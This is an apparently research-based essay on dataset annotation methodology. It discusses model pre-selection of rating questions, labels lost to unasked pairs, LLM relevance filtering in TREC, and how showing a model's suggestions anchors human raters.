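| Three raters answer the selector's five | 15,000 | 3,000 | 163 | 1,700 |
| Three raters answer the same random five | 15,000 | 3,000 | 122 | 250 |
| Three raters each answer a different random five | 15,000 | 3,000 | 122 | 750, with one answer each |
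| Twenty-four raters share all 40, five each | 120,000 | 24,000 | 979 | 2,000 |

Random questions take less time to answer than the selector's because most of them are easy, but they yield far fewer "yes" pairs. Getting three answers to every question in lists of five would take more than three times as long as the full list, almost entirely because of repeated reading. Two lists of 20 would be a more reasonable compromise, adding about 100 hours to the original 279.

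Random splitting is therefore a poor way to find rare "yes" pairs cheaply. It is much better for estimating how common something is, such as how often the chatbot flatters its users, because the builders know the chance that each pair was asked. It also works better when items are short, since reading a tweet eight times as often takes little extra time.

Another approach is to get more judgments from each reading. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, asked professional translators to rate Japanese translations of English material, one to four at a time. The average time per translated segment fell from 77.8 seconds with one translation to 53.7 with three, a 31% reduction, then rose to 59.3 with four. Different annotators' scores were also closest with three. However, annotators marked only 1.5 errors per segment with three translations, compared with 1.9 with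 one, so they may have looked at each less closely. The time saving is larger than the 10% from pre-filled errors and doesn't require a model, although the two studies used different languages and annotators. Builders of a chatbot dataset could similarly have raters judge several replies to the same prompt together.

The most direct way to reduce fatigue is to shorten sessions. In the laboratory study *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), participants began to show signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling. The WMT organisers divided their 2025 ESA work into tasks of about an hour. For the two language pairs with a more detailed procedure, they limited documents to 12 source sentences because they worried about fatigue. Neither project compared labels from short and long sessions, so an hour is a sensible but untested rule of thumb.

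Long gaps between sessions may also cause problems. In the Setswana project, agreement was lowest when the students labelled the same tweet more than a day apart, and Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend a fixed period for completing each batch. Short sessions close together would fit both findings. Builders can also shuffle the questions for each rater so that the same ones don't always come last, though this doesn't reduce fatigue.

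A more elaborate idea is to give work to the least tired annotators. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that considers annotators' mood, fatigue and past accuracy, and found that it reduced labelling errors. But the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue worsened their performance by 2% or 4%. The benefit for real raters depends on how much fatigue affects their work, which the simulation could not measure.

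## Labels lost because a question was never asked

A shorter list saves time and money but leaves out some pairs whose true answer is "yes". If the builders record every unasked pair as "no", each of these pairs gets a wrong label that looks the same as the thousands of correct "no" labels.

### Lower prevalence, perfect recall

Suppose a dataset has N pairs and the true answer is "yes" for P of them. The true prevalence, meaning the share of pairs that are "yes", is P ÷ N. The selector sends raters a share s of the true "yes" pairs, the raters make no mistakes, and the builders record all unasked pairs as "no". The finished dataset then has s × P "yes" labels, which gives:

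- Measured prevalence = s × P ÷ N, or s times the true prevalence
- The selector's measured recall = (s × P) ÷ (s × P) = 100%

The second result holds however poor the selector is, because only pairs the selector chose have gold "yes" labels. The selector's true recall is s.

In the invented dataset, the top-five rule kept 1,700 of the 2,000 true "yes" pairs. A slightly weaker selector that catches 80% gives these figures:

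| | Truth | Finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" pairs | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Prevalence | 5% | 4% |
| Selector's recall | 80% | 100% |

Anyone who knew that s was 0.8 could correct the prevalence by dividing 4% by 0.8. But nobody can work out s from the raters' answers alone. The same 1,600 "yes" labels could come from 2,000 true "yes" pairs and a selector that catches 80% of them, or from 3,200 and a selector that catches 50%. Raters would see the same pairs and give the same answers either way. To tell the two cases apart, people have to judge some of the unasked pairs, for example in an audit sample.

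Checking a few unasked pairs is not enough to detect the lost labels. The 400 lost "yes" pairs are only 1.1% of the 35,000 pairs that nobody judged, so a builder who checked 50 of the 35,000 at random would find no lost "yes" pairs more than half the time.

Some comparisons are still accurate despite the missing labels. If the selector catches the same share of flattery in the old and new versions of a chatbot, the ratio between their measured flattery rates is correct. Comparisons between questions are less reliable because the selector may be much better at some than at others. Suppose 100 conversations contain flattery and 60 contain swearing, and the selector catches 40% of the flattery and 95% of the swearing. The dataset will have 40 conversations with flattery and 57 with swearing, so swearing will wrongly appear more common.

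The lost labels also change other models' scores, by an amount that depends on how closely their mistakes resemble the selector's.

### A filter on search results

The largest practical trial of a language model as a filter took place in the retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track of the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In RAG, a system looks up passages before writing an answer. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues compared fully manual judging, filtering, post-editing and full automation using 77 runs, each of which is one system's ranked list of passages for every query.

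UMBRELA, the GPT-4o-based tool that did the filtering, grades passages from 0 to 3, where 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query. The pools that assessors had to judge were 38% smaller with filtering and 41% smaller with post-editing than the manual pools.

Ranking systems by UMBRELA's grades alone gave nearly the same order as fully manual judging. Kendall's tau was 0.89, which means the two rankings put about 5.5% of pairs of systems in opposite orders ((1 − 0.89) ÷ 2). Involving people through filtering or post-editing did not raise the correlation with manual judging. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judgments for ranking systems, and that the mixed arrangements brought no "obvious tangible benefits" for their extra cost.

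This is weak evidence about what the filter lost. Each arrangement covered different queries, so assessors never judged both a filtered and a complete pool for the same query. Rankings can also stay stable when the filter removes relevant passages, as long as the loss affects all the systems about equally.

The fully manual queries allow a more direct check, because assessors judged the complete pools for these queries and UMBRELA graded the same passages. If UMBRELA graded a passage 0 and an assessor found it relevant, the filter would have hidden it. Upadhyay and colleagues found disagreements in both directions, but assessors were usually stricter than UMBRELA. For a filter, grading too generously is the better kind of error, since it only takes up some of an assessor's time.

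Filtering cut the average pool by 117 passages, so even a low error rate could hide a fair number of relevant ones. If assessors would have found 5% of the removed passages relevant, the filter would hide about six per query.

Earlier tests suggest that such errors occur. *UMBRELA* (2024) reports that the tool recognised roughly 75% of the passages that people had labelled irrelevant in five older TREC collections. In the 2019 collection, it also gave a 0 to many passages that people had given a 3, the top grade. Some of those human grades may be wrong, but a filter would have removed the passages before anyone could check.

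Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the conclusion that UMBRELA can stand in for people. They argue that the overall tau is high partly because weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones. Among the 20 systems that assessors ranked highest, tau was only 0.51, so the two methods ordered about 24% of pairs differently. Comparisons among top systems matter most to researchers trying to improve on the best existing ones. But the manual ranking rests on only 27 queries, and closely matched systems might also swap places if different people judged them. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise.

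Their second objection is that developers can exploit automatic judging. Clarke's team entered a run that sorted passages mainly by GPT-4o's preferences and grades. The run came fifth when scored with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with the assessors'.

They also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to re-sort its results. The systems improved according to human judgments, but UMBRELA became much worse at ranking them. Tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the assessors' fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. Twelve systems had NDCG scores above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors'. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are near the top.

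These objections concern full automation and apply only partly to filtering. With a filter, people still grade every passage that remains, so irrelevant passages that UMBRELA rates as relevant don't inflate a system's score. But a system that recognises relevant passages better than UMBRELA gets no credit for the ones UMBRELA has removed, so the filter can still hide real improvements.

Later TREC results give more reason for caution about automatic labels. The 2025 RAG track invited teams to submit automatic relevance judgments and received 36 runs from five groups. The best runs agreed with human assessors on only 30% to 34% of judgments, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). Agreement on individual labels is a harder test than agreement on system rankings, because errors can cancel out when systems are scored across many passages.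 But agreement on rankings was also only moderate in another 2025 track, on helping readers assess the trustworthiness of news, where an automatic judge's ranking of 33 runs had a tau of 0.678 with the human ranking (*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026)).

*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o in the same role, while smaller models did worse. This is a problem for pre-selection, where builders often want a small, cheap model to do the first pass. In another 2025 track, people did all the relevance judging, with assessors in each language reviewing every pooled document (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

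### Searching whole documents for missed links

Few projects measure what their selector missed, because this requires the exhaustive work that the selector was meant to avoid. In *ABCD-LINK*, Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) measured it for a small part of their data. Their annotators looked for links between sentences in two documents. In one dataset, a link connected a comment in a peer review to the sentence in the paper that it discussed. In the other, a link connected sentences that stated the same fact in two news articles.

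A search model first ranked the sentences in the second document by their similarity to a given sentence in the first. A language model, Qwen2.5, then picked the ones it classified as linked. For each review sentence, annotators saw up to three suggestions from this combined system, three from the search model alone and two sentences drawn at random. For each news sentence, they saw up to two from the combined system, two from the search model alone and one drawn at random.

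Annotators accepted 57% of the suggestions that came only from the combined system and 73% of those that both methods made. These are good results, but they measure precision and give no information about links that neither method suggested.

To estimate recall, one member of the team took random sentences from the first documents and searched the whole second document for every link. The search stopped at 102 links for reviews and 80 for news, about 10% as many as in the main datasets. The combined system had found 77% of these links for news and 59% for reviews. When limited to the few suggestions that annotators had room to see, its recall stayed at 77% for news but fell to 43% for reviews.

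Under the same limit, the search model's suggestions had a recall of 18% for reviews. Together, the two methods showed annotators between 43% and 61% of the true review links, depending on how much they overlapped. With s in that range, the review dataset would contain only about half of the true links.

The estimates are rough. With around 100 links, chance could move them by about ten percentage points in either direction. They also assume that one person found every link. If that person missed any, the true recall would differ from the estimate.

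The random sentences are another sign of missing links. Annotators accepted 4.3% of them as links in the review dataset, a low rate that Basch and colleagues take as evidence that links rarely arise by chance. But annotators never saw most of the sentences in a paper. If 4.3% of 100 unseen sentences were linked to a review comment, the dataset would be missing about four links for that comment.

Exhaustive checking was extremely slow, taking about 11 hours for the 102 review links and about five for the 80 news links. At that rate, the full review dataset would have taken around 110 hours, whereas an annotator with suggestions needed about 15 minutes per pair of documents, or five hours for all 20 pairs. This difference explains why builders use suggestions. Checking a small part of the data exhaustively is still worthwhile, because the 11-hour check of review links revealed a large gap that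 the acceptance rates had not.

### When earlier systems choose what people judge

Search researchers have studied the same problem for decades. In pooling, assessors judge only the documents that a set of contributing systems ranked highly, and evaluators usually count all other documents as irrelevant. If a new system finds a relevant document outside the pool, its score will be too low. The contributing systems face less risk because assessors judged their top results.

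Pooling has an advantage over using a single selector because a relevant document is lost only if every contributor misses it. If three systems each found 80% of the relevant documents and their mistakes were independent, together they would find 99.2%. Real systems tend to make similar mistakes, so the benefit depends on how different they are.

The best evidence in favour of pooling comes from a collection built in 1999 for the eighth TREC. Assessors judged 86,830 documents for 50 topics, drawn from the top 100 documents in each of 71 runs. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested whether this collection was fair to newer systems in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* They added three runs from neural networks, two from an updated keyword method, and 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool.

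Assessors judged 3,842 previously unjudged documents that these runs ranked in their top 50, and only 158 were relevant. When the team added the new judgments and ranked all the systems again, tau between the old and new rankings was above 0.99.

Another test produced a loss close to the one in the invented dataset. The team removed the relevant documents that only manual runs, in which a person had helped with the search, had found. The new runs recovered fewer than 100 of these 1,131 documents, so the collection lost about a fifth of its 4,728 relevant documents. The ranking of systems still hardly changed, with a tau of 0.98 or higher on both measures. The manual runs were so far ahead that they kept their lead, and most automatic runs had never found the missing documents. A dataset can therefore rank systems well even when it gives a badly wrong figure for how common something is.

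The 1999 collection was unusually thorough, however, and the neural systems were not very strong. They had been trained on other data, and two of the three scored below the basic keyword method. A better system might have found more of the missing documents, although Voorhees and colleagues doubt that any system would find enough to change the ranking much.

In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) got a less reassuring result with shallower pools. They used runs from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, where assessors had judged the top ten results from both traditional and neural systems. To simulate an older collection, they built pools from a random half of the traditional runs, then compared the resulting rankings with those from the full pool.

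With NDCG as the score, traditional pools gave a tau for the neural systems of 0.68 for document search and 0.57 for passage search. Pools from half of the neural runs gave a tau for the other neural systems of 0.84 and 0.87. With a score based only on the position of the first relevant result, traditional pools gave a tau of −0.12 for documents and almost exactly zero for passages, so they ranked the neural systems no better than chance.

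Part of the difference probably comes from the size of the pools. The document task had only 11 traditional runs but 27 neural ones, so half of the neural runs made a much larger pool. This may also be why neural pools ranked the remaining traditional systems more accurately than traditional pools did. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more runs, and more varied ones, could make the pools more reliable. Their results are compatible with those from 1999, since a deep pool from 71 runs leaves far fewer gaps than a shallow pool from five or six.

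A more recent test shows how much the effect can vary between datasets. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) compared 11 search systems from six families. For each family, they counted the documents that only that family had contributed as irrelevant. The table shows how many pairs of systems changed places and the largest resulting drop in NDCG.

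| Dataset | Pairs that changed places | Largest drop in NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (biomedical research) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (finance) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0 | 0.008 |

The families' results overlapped more on Natural Questions, so removing one family left fewer gaps. Because GPT-4.1 supplied all the relevance labels, these figures measure the effect of an incomplete pool, not label accuracy.

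Nelson and colleagues recommend having the model judge any new documents whenever a new system joins the comparison. This removed all 19 ranking errors, but that result was guaranteed because they used the complete pool to define the correct ranking. The same remedy would work for a dataset of conversations. Whenever a tested model answered "yes" to an unasked pair, the builders could send that pair to raters. But they would have to keep paying raters for as long as people used the dataset.

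### Raters miss labels too

Raters given the full list would still overlook some true "yes" answers, particularly when positive cases are rare, so the labels lost to a selector have to be weighed against the ones raters would miss. The comparison so far has assumed that they would miss none.

*WhoSaidIt*, the project on speakers' attributes, relabelled a subset of its data under more detailed guidelines. Measured against the revised labels, the original annotations had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but their recall was often only about 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female". Annotators were usually right when they assigned a label, but they seem to have left out many that they should have assigned.

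The recall figures probably exaggerate the problem because the subset contained about twice as many disagreements as agreements between annotators and a language model. Suppose the model caught all of 1,000 true labels and annotators caught 900. They would disagree on 100 labels and agree on 900. A sample with all the disagreements but only a tenth of the agreements would contain 100 misses and 90 catches, so the annotators' recall would appear to be 47% instead of 90%. The new guidelines also widened some definitions, so some of the apparent omissions may have been correct under the old rules.

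The high precision is more convincing because the subset over-represented cases where an annotator had assigned a label and the model had not. If annotators were often wrong in those cases, precision should have been lower.

If people do miss half of the positives on a long list, pre-selection could produce a more complete dataset. In the invented example, raters given all 40 questions would find 1,000 of the 2,000 true "yes" pairs. A selector that catches 80% would send them 1,600, and they would need to recognise only 62.5% of those to find as many. Asking directly about flattery could well make it easier to notice, but the *WhoSaidIt* figures don't test this.

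Raters also give wrong "yes" answers, and a longer list gives them more chances to do so. Suppose raters recognise every true "yes", but 1% of the "no" pairs they judge end up labelled "yes". The full list then produces 380 false "yes" labels and a measured prevalence of nearly 6%, while the five-question list produces 34 and a prevalence of 4.1%. The true prevalence is 5%, so the two methods are wrong by almost the same amount, in opposite directions. Builders can detect some rater errors by comparing several raters' answers to the same question, but they can't do this for pairs that raters were never asked about.

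Another possible safeguard is to let raters add what the model missed. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for a dataset of 15-second videos of people talking. A model drafted a list of visible or audible cues, such as a raised eyebrow or a pause. Annotators then accepted, corrected or deleted each cue, and could add their own. The 24 annotators judged 45,609 drafted cues and added 605, about one for every 75 drafts.

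The model may have missed more cues than the annotators added, because their job was to verify its drafts, not to search each video for everything it had overlooked. They had to give a verdict on every draft, and for facial expressions and actions they also had to adjust the timing and draw a box around the relevant part of the picture. Adding a cue meant more work, so they had little reason to look for others. Some annotators may not have checked even the drafts carefully. Kang and colleagues removed about 8% of the submitted videos because the annotators' acceptance rates were suspiciously high.

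The number of additions depends both on how many cues the model missed and on how often annotators noticed and added them. The team could have separated the two by secretly deleting some correct cues from the drafts and counting how many the annotators restored. Based on the 605 additions, the estimated number of cues the model missed would be about 670 if annotators restored nine in ten, but about 6,050 if they restored one in ten.

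## How being shown the model's choice changes raters' answers

The model that selects the questions can also influence how raters answer them. A rater may answer a question about flattery differently after learning that a model picked it, or after an hour of questions whose answer is usually "yes".

### A hint, an anchor and a threshold

Raters can pick up hints about the answers from a short list of questions. If one of only five questions about a conversation is whether the reply flatters the user, the rater may suspect that somebody has already noticed flattery. Survey researchers study a related habit called acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, which is that people first accept a statement to understand it, then reconsider it only if they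 have the ability and motivation.

That research concerns questionnaires, so applying it to rating conversations is an inference. In VoiceNet, the speech dataset, a habit of saying "yes" could explain why experts so often heard emotions that the classifier had ranked low, but raters mostly answered "no" to the questions about speaking style.

Anchoring requires the rater to see a verdict, such as a ticked box or a score, which is more explicit than a question. The rater's answer then shifts towards that verdict. Researchers have tested this directly with suggested labels, but not with selected questions.

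A rater's threshold is the amount of evidence they require before answering "yes". A rater who sees flattery in every third conversation may have a different threshold for calling a polite reply flattery than one who rarely sees it. Psychologists have tested this effect many times with images, but that it applies to ratings of chatbot conversations is an inference.

Hiding the model's verdict from raters stops it from anchoring their answers. Raters can still take a hint from which questions they are given, and they can still shift their threshold for answering "yes" based on how often the answer is "yes".

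Wikipedia provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Its RCFilters tool flags edits that a machine-learning model scores as probably damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) estimates the effect of these flags by comparing edits that scored just above and just below a cutoff. The cutoffs are arbitrary, so these edits should be about equally bad. Editors reverted the flagged ones more often. This is close to visible pre-selection, but a flag also draws more people to an edit, so the extra reverts may come from attention and not from a change in anyone's judgment. Editors were also less likely to undo a revert if the original edit had been flagged. Those reverts may have been sound, or later editors may have trusted the same flag.

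### Suggested labels for community conversations

The most detailed test of anchoring is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations of quotations from two sets of recorded conversations. New Yorkers discussed health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic, and people in Boston discussed local issues before the 2021 mayoral election. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations per set with all the themes that applied, choosing from 20 themes for New York and 41 for Boston.

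A control group for each city worked without suggestions. For New York, three other groups saw labels from GPT-4, each in a different form:

- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- highlighting on the suggested answers in the form itself

A fifth New York group saw a plain list from the open model Llama 3.1 70B. For Boston, the team tested only GPT-4's plain list.

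For the New York quotations, the table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the raters also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the labels.

| Raters who chose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling raters that the tags came from AI made little difference. Highlighting had its clearest effect on how often raters were unanimous, with 38% of the suggested labels chosen by all five. Llama's suggestions were somewhat less persuasive, and 65% of them were chosen by at least three raters.

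Majority voting can turn a moderate change in individual answers into a much larger change in the final labels. If each of five raters independently chooses a label with a probability of 45%, at least three of them choose it 41% of the time. If the probability rises to 70%, at least three choose it 84% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real labels vary in how obvious they are, but it shows that overlap with the model's choices can double without raters accepting every choice they are shown.

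Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to score the models. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York themes was 0.47 on the control group's labels and 0.79 on labels from people who had seen its list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on labels made with Llama's assistance. The models' answers were the same in both cases, so the higher scores came only from the change in raters' labels. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for remarks about trust in community organisations but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of the post-pandemic future, probably because unassisted raters already agreed with its labels there.

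The suggestions also changed the labels enough that an analyst could draw quite different conclusions about the speakers. The control group found four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Raters shown GPT-4's plain list found 19, which tied this theme for second place among the speakers' personal motivations.

The experiment can't show which set is better. Unassisted crowdworkers had only low to medium agreement on these themes, and people who look for 20 themes in a passage will overlook some, so GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had missed. But the experiment does show that a human majority is not an independent check on a model when everyone in it has seen the model's answer.

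The suggestions didn't save time either. Raters spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York quotation without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels and 91 seconds with Llama's. In Boston the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds with suggestions. Assisted raters also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the suggestions themselves may not have slowed them down. Assisted New York raters felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

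All of these raters still had to consider every question on the list, so the experiment did not test pre-selection. It does give a rough upper limit for the effect of visible pre-selection, because a rater who sees five questions and knows that a model expects "yes" to each gets much the same signal as a rater who sees five suggested tags. In a similarly ambiguous task, the model's expected answers could therefore influence raters as much as the table shows, but there is little reason to expect those answers themselves to have a stronger effect. If builders hide the expected answers, raters may still take a hint from the choice of questions, which the experiment did not measure. Anchoring may also be weaker among experts, like the professional translators who kept editing GEMBA's marks at a steady rate.

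### The effort of disagreeing

Raters may also accept a suggestion because rejecting it is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

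Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics found no difference in accuracy.

When a yes/no question has a follow-up, raters may favour the answer that avoids the extra work. If those who answer "yes" to the flattery question then have to mark the flattering sentence, this could bias them towards "no" and partly cancel a bias towards "yes" from the selector. The two biases are hard to measure and unlikely to cancel exactly. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

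The team also made the first three figures all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. This had no meaningful effect on the workers' answers for the seven tables that followed. Early errors apparently don't permanently reduce workers' trust in the model, and early correct figures don't make workers careless, at least over ten tables. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference either.

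Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. People who had not taken the survey, more than half of the sample, performed much like those with favourable views. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain part of the difference. Even so, when raters can see a model's verdict, the labels probably depend partly on who is hired.

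Workers caught most of the simple errors (82% of the figures with altered digits and 77% of those copied from the wrong cell), but only 31% of the errors that couldn't be spotted without understanding the reporting rules. Since every worker saw suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors came from anchoring and how many from the difficulty of the task.

### When agreement rises

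Dataset builders often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good labels. In *SODA-EVAL*, a paper on the dialogue dataset of that name, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had five people rate 100 machine-written replies from 1 to 5. They then showed the raters GPT-4's list of problems with each reply, such as a contradiction or needless repetition, but not GPT-4's own rating, and let them change their ratings.

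The average correlation between one rater's scores and the group's mean rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The correlation between the raters' combined scores and GPT-4's also rose, from 0.73 to 0.82. Mendonça and colleagues took the increase in agreement as a sign that GPT-4's lists could help crowdworkers notice more problems.

GPT-4's lists of problems may have worked partly as useful reminders. In a separate check, people judged 86% of GPT-4's decisions about problems correct, and a rater who had missed a real contradiction should lower the score. But raters changed their scores only where GPT-4 had listed a problem, and mostly downwards, which is also what they would do if they simply deferred to it. GPT-4 had also written its list before choosing its own rating, so raters who trusted the list would tend to move towards that rating even if the list was wrong. Adding a few false problems to the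 lists would have helped to distinguish useful reminders from anchoring.

A calculation shows why agreement can't settle the matter. Suppose a model and three raters working on their own each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time. The raters are then shown the model's answer, and each copies it half of the time and judges independently the other half.

| | No suggestion | Suggestion shown |
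|---|---|---|
| One rater is correct | 80% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 76% |
| The majority label is correct | 90% | 85% |
| The model matches the majority label | 74% | 91% |

When raters are shown the model's choice, they agree with each other more, but their labels become less accurate. A majority vote can correct many mistakes when raters work alone, because they make different ones, but raters who copy the same suggestion share its mistakes. Scoring the model against these labels also makes it look far better than it is, because the labels contain many of its errors.

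If the model were right 95% of the time, the same copying would raise the accuracy of the majority label from 90% to 94%. Agreement between two raters would also rise, to about 80%. A builder who sees only the higher agreement can't tell whether the labels have improved. The same is true when human labels match a suggestion more often because raters can see it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reported an increase in matches from 56% to 72% with a visible suggestion, across two different sets of topics.

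To find out how the model's suggestion changes raters' answers, dataset builders need labels from people who never saw it, preferably experts with time to check carefully. Agreement between raters who did see the suggestion has a narrower use, which is to measure how consistently people respond to the same material and the same prompt.

### Lists dense with "yes"

In the invented dataset, the top-five rule raises the share of true "yes" pairs among the pairs raters see from 5% to 34%. Experiments with images suggest that this increase could shift raters' thresholds for answering "yes" even if nobody mentions the model.

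*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students identified cancerous white blood cells, called blasts. Before each block of images, the experimenters told the students what share of the cells were blasts. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51% of the blasts on average. As blasts became more common, the students missed fewer of them but wrongly flagged more of the other cells. When blasts made up 90% of the cells, the students wrongly flagged more than half of the others.

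Majority voting did not fix the errors at these extremes. If each rater is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5. With p = 0.4, for example, the majority is right only 35% of the time. The students' votes followed this pattern, and groups of seven missed more blasts in the 10% blocks than single students did.

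Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. Raters also saw images with known answers, on which they got immediate feedback. When blasts made up 20% of the known images too, people who answered yes or no missed roughly 35% to 40% of the unlabelled blasts. When half the known images were blasts, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Because the unlabelled images had the same mix in both cases, the known images alone had moved raters' threshold for answering yes. Dataset builders who test raters with known answers should therefore choose the mix of "yes" and "no" carefully.

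*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, although they were no worse at telling targets from other items. This reluctance increased more when people learned after each answer whether it was right. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, so the average increase may be too high.

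Without feedback, the shift can disappear or reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that novices and experts adjusted their thresholds only when they received feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin lesions, found that rare disease made volunteers more cautious only when they received feedback, and that this caution carried over into the next block of images. Caruso and colleagues describe some classification experiments without feedback in which people shifted the opposite way, widening a category to include milder cases as examples of it became rare.

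These results make it hard to predict how a dense list would change ratings of conversations, because raters of text often get no feedback. If the list works as it did for the students with the blood cells, raters will catch more true flattery but also flag more innocent politeness. If it works as in the experiments on widening categories, raters who see a lot of flattery might instead call only the worst cases flattery. The students also had no feedback during the main blocks, but they knew the share of blasts in advance. Telling raters that the model chose questions it expects to be "yes" could have a similar effect.

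A shift towards "yes" could offset raters' tendency to miss rare positives. But prevalence figures and comparisons with an older, unfiltered dataset would then reflect changes in how raters answer as well as changes in the conversations.

### Hiding, mixing and waiting

The simplest remedy is to hide the selector's scores and reasons. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compared labelling with and without a model's answers. Two annotators first checked a model's emotion labels on 40 texts, then assigned labels without seeing the model's. Agreement fell only slightly when the model's labels were hidden, but the work took about 50% longer, so the team showed the labels for the remaining 160 texts. The comparison is too small to rule out a meaningful effect of the model's labels on the annotators' answers.

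The extra time is also less relevant to pre-selection. Suggested labels can save time only if raters see them, but a selector shortens the list of questions even when its verdict is hidden, so there is little reason to show raters the verdict.

Hiding the scores may not be enough if the order of the items reveals them. Early TREC organisers sorted documents by identifier so that assessors couldn't tell which ones the search systems had ranked highly. NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, instead put the documents most likely to be relevant first. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) compared this order with a random one, using 259,000 labels for 32,375 topic-document pairs.

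The order of the documents made no substantial difference to the time spent on each one, and its effect on agreement was probably too small to matter. But assessors who saw likely relevant documents first tended to favour documents that many systems had ranked highly, and the ranking of the search systems could differ considerably depending on which order produced the labels. Builders who measured only speed and agreement would have missed these effects. Shuffling a rater's questions takes little effort and is a sensible precaution when a selector ranks questions by score.

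Builders can also mix in questions that the selector rejected, as the VoiceNet team did, so that raters can't assume the expected answer is "yes". A small check in *Edit Recommendation* (2026) did this and also hid the model's decisions. An annotator judged 50 predictions the model had accepted and 50 it had rejected, and agreed with its decisions on 93 of the 100. An annotator who always said "yes" would have agreed on only 50, so the result is much more informative than a check of accepted predictions alone. However, the check relied on one annotator, and it measured the model's accuracy rather than the effect of mixing on the annotator's answers.

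In the invented dataset, adding five random rejected questions to each conversation would lower the share of "yes" pairs from 34% to about 17%. At four seconds per easy question, this would add 20 seconds to the 195 that each rater already spends. However, raters may recognise the additions. A question about threats of violence in a chat about pasta is obviously filler, so the flattery question would still suggest a "yes" as strongly as before. Questions that scored just below the selector's cutoff would be harder to recognise as filler, but they would take longer to answer.

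Showing raters the model's answer only after they have given their own is useful when dataset builders want both. *WhoSaidIt* delayed showing model outputs because of concerns about anchoring. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations with language models, annotators first labelled every item independently. Where they disagreed with the model, they then saw its label and reasons and said whether the label was acceptable. *DyMT-ESB* used these second answers only to study ambiguous cases and left them out of its main measure of agreement.

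That separation is essential because raters review only their disagreements with the model. They can move towards the model in those cases, but nobody rechecks the cases where both made the same mistake. If the revised answers replace the originals, agreement with the model can only stay the same or rise. Soda-Eval's raters also gave independent first scores, and the delay protected only those scores from the model's influence. Builders who use delayed display should therefore keep both answers and score models on the first.

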